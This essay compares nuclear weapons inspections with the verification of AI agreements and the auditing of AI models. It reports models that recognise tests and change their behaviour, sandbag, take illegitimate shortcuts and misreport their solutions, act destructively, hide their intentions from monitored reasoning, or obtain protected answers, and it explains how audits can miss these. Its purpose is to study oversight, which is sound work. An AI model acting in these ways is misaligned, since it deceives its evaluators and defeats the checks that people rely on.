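*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspection into two tests, much as the IAEA came to do after its failure in Iraq. The test of correctness would check that declared training runs were what the developer said they were. The test of completeness would check that nobody was using chips for anything undeclared, at either a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper proposes six layers of verification. It says that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance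 alone, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Counterpart in Iraq or Iran | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Enrichment monitors on Iran's gas pipes | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that other states may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Cameras in centrifuge workshops | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
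| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors compare the declared work with the total the data centre did | Material balance | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in private | The engineer who described Iraq's magnets | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between answers | UNSCOM's interviews with scientists | People may lie well |
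| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | The satellites that followed Iraq's convoy | Outsiders cannot easily check the results |

Satellite images rank below all six and serve as a supplement. A large data centre is hard to hide from above, but a picture cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Iraq also disguised the power supply at Tarmiya by burying the cable. Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips and check the serial numbers, but a chip training a banned model looks the same as one training a permitted model.

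The power meters are meant to solve this by letting inspectors do a material balance for computing time. The developer declares each job and supplies the code and data. Inspectors re-run parts of each job on computers they trust to check that they produce the reported results. They then use the power readings to estimate the data centre's total computing, and check whether the declared jobs add up to it.

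Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 5,000 of them for three months. These numbers are invented.

Chip-hours available in a year = 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million

Chip-hours in the secret run = 5,000 × 2,190 = 11 million, or 12.5% of the total

If inspectors could account for computing time to within 1%, they would easily notice the gap. The re-running matters because the owner would then have to disguise the run as declared work.

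Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, including various ways of cheating. But many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested, and the authors expect that states could get round the chip-based layers of verification until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. Inspectors cannot meter a building they do not know exists, so they would probably depend on leads to find a secret data centre, as they did to find secret nuclear plants.

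*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a state is observing a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. He first suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family, which the first defector to describe Iraq's calutrons badly needed.

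Two of Scher's other suggestions look weaker in light of Iraq. He proposes that a researcher's home government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. Rihab Taha was afraid of Saddam and so never told UN inspectors where her team had dumped its anthrax, and an official in the room would make that kind of fear worse. Scher also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any site in any member state at short notice, without the state being able to refuse. No state has ever used this power. The IAEA had never used its right to special inspections before 1991 either, so such a right may have little effect in practice.

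### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are easier to control at the source than uranium. Iraq got uranium from three foreign countries and from its own phosphate ore, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. Scher names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, and suggests monitoring what they produce. If inspectors knew how many chips each factory had made, they could ask where all of them were. Monitoring works less well for a state with its own chip factory, such as China, where SMIC is based, and for chips sold before the monitoring began.

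**Physical signature.** Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even in a renovated workshop. Chips leave no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to find them running or find records of them. Running chips use electricity and give off heat. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kW, 5,000 chips need about 7 megawatts, close to the 7.4-megawatt supply that looked out of place in a physics building at Tuwaitha. But a supply of that size would attract no attention at a commercial data centre.

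**Dual use.** Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, so a stock enriched to 60% is suspicious in itself. No similar measurement of chips shows what they are used for. They are more like the fermenters at Al Hakam, which could make animal feed or anthrax. Inspectors would have to examine the computation itself, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

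Inspectors can track uranium by material balance because a kilogram that leaves one store has to be somewhere else. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector can't tell how many copies exist by finding the original file where it should be.

### Why research and stolen weights are harder to find

Inspectors might therefore catch a large secret training run, the nearest equivalent of an enrichment plant. They would have much more trouble detecting research into better algorithms, which let a developer get a stronger model from the same chips. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or by another measure with about 10²¹ operations. He considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

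If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little under half of an H100's top speed, an experiment of that size takes

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million chip-seconds, or about 700 chip-hours

Eight chips could finish the experiment in under four days. In the data centre described above, a 1% accounting error is 876,000 chip-hours, enough to hide more than 1,200 such experiments. Inspectors using these accounts would detect a secret training run but miss years of secret research.

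The IAEA had the same difficulty with Iran's weapons research. Much of that research needed no uranium, and the agency learned of it mainly through documents. Scher expects AI researchers to leave records too, because they benefit from recording their experiments. He also points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. He thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview or watch.

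This last advantage may not last long. AI companies are trying to automate research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. He notes that these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections. A secret project that needed only a few people would have fewer potential defectors, and defectors supplied some of the best leads in Iraq.

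A state that steals a model's weights never has to train the model, so inspectors who account for its chips will find no discrepancy. Iran saved time in a similar way by buying centrifuge drawings from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, but it still needed years to build working machines, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips. Running many copies takes a lot of chips, so inspectors might notice large-scale use even if they missed the theft.

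### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders already inspect some AI companies by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about the system they examined. They might find a dangerous ability that the company had overlooked, but would probably miss a second model nobody had mentioned. IAEA inspectors were in much the same position at Tuwaitha before 1991. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on trust and look at the company as a whole, so they could also notice that staff were not following the company's safety policy. Auditors assume even less at AAL-3, but they could rule out significant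 deception by the company only at AAL-4.

The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change this. One reason, which the chip proposals suggest, may be that an auditor can't rule out deception without knowing that the company's records cover all of its computing, and the instruments that might establish this are still mostly designs. The authors also want many more qualified auditors, and rules to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.

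They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. They propose that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. The IAEA tries to check highly enriched uranium every month for a similar reason.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea.

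Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

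METR has also worked inside OpenAI. It and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found weaknesses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

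METR's closeness to Anthropic is a fair worry, but METR has been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. The more serious problem is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Scher's precedent for resident inspectors is the American nuclear regulator, which has kept them at every nuclear power station since 1978 and has legal authority to do so, whereas METR works in Anthropic's offices with the company's permission. Iran had also agreed to wider inspections, and it ended them in February 2021.

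### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's most detailed inspection so far tested Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its own development. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for anyone to control.

Anthropic's declaration was a public risk report in August 2026. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. From one of the indicators in the private report, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was close to literally true, but "roughly two" would have given readers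 a different impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff (the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time) interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

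Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a commercial form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman modelled for Iraq.

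An outsider can therefore check only part of the argument. The main published evidence is an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. A sceptic could argue from these figures alone that little had changed. METR's confidence comes largely from evidence that readers cannot see. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have interpreted it differently.

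METR did at least secure the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. UNSCOM gave no such warning in 1995, when it left out Hussein Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to company boards and sometimes to regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Either step would let somebody outside both organisations check METR's reasoning without revealing the redacted material to Anthropic's competitors.

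Anthropic also restricted what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figures might have been embarrassing, or only commercially sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a party refuses to cooperate, inspectors could presume a violation or treat the refusal itself as a breach of procedure. Iraq is a strong argument for the second option, because Washington took Saddam's refusals of access as evidence of hidden weapons when he was mostly protecting himself. It seems sensible to conclude from the dropped check only that nobody outside Anthropic has verified how it divides its computing power.

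### Are developers like hostile states?

Designing inspections of AI companies for a party as deceptive as Saddam's Iraq may seem excessive. Anthropic invited its inspectors in, gave them a private report that was less reassuring than the public one, and let them say so. Scher himself describes the established developers as generally law-abiding. Company employees can also resign and talk to journalists at far less risk than Iraqi scientists faced. Treating a cooperative company as a suspect could make it less willing to admit inspectors, and suspicious inspectors make false accusations. The smooth inspections in South Africa suggest that a cooperative approach can work.

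Defenders of tougher inspection reply that it has to be ready before trust breaks down. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading companies have broken safety commitments, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products, and competition gives even well-meaning companies a reason to cut corners. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's bomb programme to agree the Additional Protocol. Instruments for checking chips may also take years to develop, and a government that waited until a crisis to seek them would not have them in time.

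The loss of monitoring in Iran adds a more practical reason to start early. Chips sold before anyone starts counting would be as hard to trace as Iran's uncounted centrifuges, and factories are shipping more chips every month. A register of buyers would require no secret technology and no suspicion of any particular company. Without one, later inspectors would have to trust each owner's own count. The case is weaker for power meters, network taps and surprise visits at companies that are still cooperating, because these cost more, expose more secrets and have not yet been shown to work.

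## Inspecting an AI system that might deceive its testers

Even if a company gave auditors the right model and let them run any test and publish everything they found, the model itself could make the results wrong. Many AI models can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only in tests would pass such an audit. A model could also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities so that testers underestimate them.

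### The adversarial-agent objection

Laws, audits and treaties work fairly well against carelessness. If a company forgets to check whether its model could help someone make a virus, a rule requiring the check will expose the omission. The adversarial-agent objection is that these safeguards fail against a capable system with its own aims, because the system would plan around them. Regulators would then approve a dangerous model, and people would trust it more than if nobody had tested it.

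*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes the hardest case. In it, an AI system with hidden aims "rationally decides to always behave as though it's in an evaluation", and pursues those aims only when it is sure it is in real use. More realistic tests would not expose this system, because it does not need to recognise a test to behave well in one. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the system could never be sure it was in real use. They present this as a proposal for discussion and have not shown that it works.

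There is good evidence that models can recognise many tests. It is disputed whether any current model has hidden aims. When researchers plant secrets in models, auditors' success at finding them varies greatly.

### How far the comparison with Iraq and Iran holds

| Inspecting a state | Testing a model | What they share | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The model's answers about itself | The inspected party supplies the evidence | Officials usually know what their state has built, but a model may describe itself wrongly without having a true account to hide |
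| No-notice visit | A test that the model cannot tell from real use | Both aim to catch normal behaviour | Iraq needed hours to move equipment, but a model can change its behaviour as soon as it recognises a test |
| Particle sampling | Reading the model's internal activity | Both look for traces that the inspected party did not choose to reveal | Physics fixes what an isotope ratio means, but researchers have to infer what a pattern inside a model means |
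| Defector | A model trained to admit misconduct | Both offer inside knowledge | A defector chooses to talk, whereas a model may admit to things it never did because training rewards admissions |
| Unaccounted-for material | Unexplained behaviour | A gap proves neither guilt nor innocence | Inspectors can measure how much uranium is missing, but there is no total against which to check behaviour |

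Of the weapons inspectors' methods, the no-notice visit transfers least well to testing AI systems. Surprise worked at Fallujah in 1991 because the Iraqis had to load enormous magnets onto lorries, and two inspectors could catch up with them. A model has no equipment to move, so its testers need to make tests look like ordinary use more than they need to catch it by surprise.

Tests are hard to disguise because developers train models on vast amounts of public text, including research about how they test models. Iran would have gained a similar advantage if, as the IAEA reported, it had collected the agency's confidential documents. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from training text. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and that experiments are still under way. Secrecy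 also has a drawback for testers, because outsiders can't judge whether a test is any good unless they are told how it works.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which records came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

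These scores show what a model can do when asked, but as Li and colleagues point out, they do not show that it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on its suspicions. The scores also depend on the choice of examples. In one of their experiments, every model was more likely to judge a session to be real use if an Anthropic model had produced it, so a careless mix of examples could change which model appears most aware.

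In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models.

Developers report some of their own measurements in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. But a model can recognize that it is in a test without mentioning it, so researchers also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally, for patterns associated with thinking about tests.

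*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown of the model's turns in one set of safety tests:

| What researchers found in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the written output only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

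The activations indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns, while the model wrote about a test in only 1.1%. Someone who read only the output would have missed most of that awareness. But the activations showed no clear sign of awareness in nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test (0.8% of all turns). Activations are much harder to interpret than uranium particles, because either the method misses a good deal or a model can write about a test without the internal pattern that researchers were looking for.

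By November the figures were higher, though Anthropic had changed its measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of test transcripts the model internally treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive ...". The figure for three other recent Anthropic models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious omission, because a transcript would count towards the 43% whether the awareness made the model slightly more careful or led it to hide a theft.

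### Does awareness change behaviour?

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

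They then changed what they told the models. Telling them the task was a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's true objective moved the results substantially in one direction, and naming a false one moved them substantially in the other. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. This looks more like confusion than concealment, since a deceiver would try to do better in safety tests than in real use. But averages like these are unlikely to reveal a model that behaves normally almost all the time and waits for one rare opportunity.

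Newer evidence is more worrying but much thinner. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester describes giving Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1).

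peralice did this work in a couple of days, chose the change that seemed most telling, and softened the post's title after a reader's comment. The line might also have worked as a hint that the shortcut was unwelcome, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models respond to what they think a test is for. Even so, a tester who ran only the version with the line would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was.

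The same post reports that an automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. At first, peralice took these flags for false alarms because the model's explanations were convincing, but then looked more closely and found that the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Nobody knows which models have real hidden aims, so researchers cannot measure how often auditors find them. They can instead plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

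That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and people can play such a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a model, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, and taught each version not to admit its behaviour. The behaviours included constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

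The investigator always had an ordinary chat window, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each audit it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator had | Audits that found the secret |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 51.6–58.0%, depending on the type of opening |
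| Chat, plus summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked entirely from outside the model. One got the model to write the user's side of a conversation. When the secret was favouritism towards Anthropic, the model tended to invent users who said they worked there, which showed the investigator what to test next. With this tool, the investigator found that secret in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of some versions of the model, but it rarely did so by chat alone.

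Tools that read a model's activations helped the investigator uncover some secrets. With one of them, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, up from 1. On average, however, these tools improved results only for the models that were easiest to audit. How researchers had trained a model affected the success rate more than the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of audits of the easiest group and 22% of audits of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model would resemble.

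Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep quiet, many readily admitted their behaviour when asked. A confession can therefore be true and useful, but testers can learn little from a model's silence, since training can produce it. But the honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Testers need to check an admission they have induced against other evidence, as the CIA should have done with Curveball's story.

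These results probably overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model examined was hiding something, so *AuditBench* does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a model is hiding something.

### Can auditors detect sandbagging?

An experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did include innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless a password was present, and their better performance with the password proved that they had been hiding an ability. The other three were honest but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

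The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different instructions and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The activations had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but honest models gave similar readings, so the auditors were unsure what to trust.

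The auditors had treated oddities as signs of guilt, much as the CIA did with the tight tolerances on Iraq's aluminium tubes. Most of their methods worked in an easier practice round, where the other team had made little effort to mislead them.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Showing a model one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

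This is enough for many purposes, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can help design a weapon does not have to establish whether it was sandbagging, as long as the training brings out its full ability. UNSCOM had no comparable way to make Iraq reveal a hidden missile. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full ability than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The method also needs tasks with known correct answers, and training on different tasks did not work. With so few models and one team of auditors, the experiment cannot provide reliable error rates.

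### The risk of a false accusation

Some of the strongest criticism of research on AI deception comes from inside the same institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

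Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, has similar faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, does not define what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human motives. In one well-known story, the model GPT-4 tried to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a widely cited study of sandbagging, researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models do what they are instructed or trained to do.

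Summerfield and colleagues also answer some likely objections. One is that the danger is so great that researchers should accept weak evidence. They respond that the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence. They are right, as the American estimate of Iraq's weapons showed, but a small chance of disaster can still justify precautions. Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it is not inclined to. They accept that the ability creates some risk, but consider the risk to be of a different order if the model does what people tell it. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one important respect, because AI models are improving fast and chimpanzees were not.

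Some later work addresses part of the criticism. Taylor and colleagues included honest models, and Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and varied what the models were told. Summerfield and colleagues had also objected that a model that can tell tests from real use in other people's transcripts may not know when it is being tested itself. That objection still applies to the scores in *EvalDetectBench*, but less to Anthropic's readings of activations, which researchers take while the model is working.

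To show that a model is concealing something and not just confused, testers need evidence that it has the right answer. Summerfield and colleagues define deception as misleading someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Correct answers when nothing is at stake provide some of this evidence, and the model's activations may provide more. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. If that reading is correct, the model was not confused about the rules, though this alone does not show that it tried to hide breaking them.

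Testers also need to show that the behaviour depends on a motive. Suppose a model gets 30% of chemistry questions wrong after reading that its developer will withdraw any model that scores too well. If it also gets 30% wrong without that warning, it is probably weak at chemistry. If it gets only 5% wrong without the warning, the warning is lowering its score. Testers would then have to rule out that the model took the warning as an instruction to do badly.

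Testers can also give a model contradictory instructions in a harmless setting. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as much as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down, contradictory instructions are enough to explain its behavior in the shutdown test.

Testers will often have to decide what to make of behaviour that the evidence does not explain. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining in its August risk report that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic responded to uncertainty more carefully than the US government did over Iraq's missing weapons in 2002, but it is harder to judge whether the change was large enough.

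### Advantages that weapons inspectors never had

As a sovereign state, Iraq could expel inspectors, delay them at the gate or restrict access to sites by declaring them presidential. An AI model can do none of this, although the company that owns it can refuse access. Testers can also copy the model, look inside it and repeat an experiment with one word changed, whereas nobody could rerun 1991 to see what Saddam would have done without sanctions.

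Running many tests helps a great deal if the model recognises most of them but not all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it judges to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, each test has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of catching it misbehaving.

Chance of catching it at least once in n tests = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is 87% after 100 tests and almost 100% after 1,000. Testers would still think it was ten times rarer than it is, but they would know it existed. This assumes the tests are independent. If one designer wrote them all and they share some sign that they are tests, 1,000 may reveal little more than one. Brazilek and Ornament's system behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use, so the chance per test is zero and more tests don't help.

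Developers can also study how they made the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this partly on tests of the models, and partly on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training these models actually received. Knowing how a model was trained is like having complete records of how a state built its weapons plants, which UNSCOM never obtained. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

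### Disadvantages that weapons inspectors never faced

Iraq's engineers were capable, but UN inspectors understood calutrons and centrifuges at least as well as they did. An AI model, however, may come to understand its tests better than the people who design them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised which web-search test it was taking and obtained the protected answers. The audits of planted secrets provide little evidence about this problem, because they used fairly old, modestly capable models that were not cleverer than their investigators. Testers can use AI to help, but then they have to decide whether to trust it.

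Deterrence is also less certain. Inspectors have a fair idea of which penalties governments fear, but nobody knows whether a model would mind being retrained or switched off, or whether "mind" is even the right word. Punishing misbehaviour could also make it harder to detect. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the results suggested that the models learned to keep their intentions out of it. Sanctions similarly gave Iraqi officials a reason to hide evidence of old lies.

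### What this means for institutions

One conclusion is that inspection institutions are inadequate for this problem, because a treaty that gives auditors the right to examine a model doesn't make their tests valid. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had the models and full permission to experiment on them, and still misjudged three out of five. An international agency using the same methods would presumably make the same mistakes, and its authority would make them harder to correct. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who take verification seriously, reach a similar view of the tests in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They write that even if states could run the tests securely on the right model, the science of evaluation is so young that many important properties might remain impossible to verify.

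On this view, money and talent should go first to improving tests, developing methods of reading activations, and building models that have nothing to hide. Until those exist, a new agency would add little and might create false confidence.

The other conclusion is that institutions are still needed to run and enforce tests. Somebody has to check that the model the auditors examined is the one the company is selling, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a separate problem from whether the test works. Somebody also has to decide what the company must publish. Anthropic chose to report how often evaluation awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices but, according to cheema, gave little indication of what difference it made. A regulator could require companies to run each safety test in versions that differ only in how much they seem like tests, and to publish the difference in results.

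Institutions also have to act on the results. The IAEA was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in March 2003 but could not make anyone act on its findings. A perfect test for deception would be just as ineffective if a company could release a model that failed it.

The adversarial-agent objection is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on institutions alone than against having them. It also applies to some of their tests more than others. In the sandbagging experiment, one correct example was enough to bring out abilities that models were hiding, so there is already a partly workable test for rules based on what a model can do, but not for rules based on what it intends.
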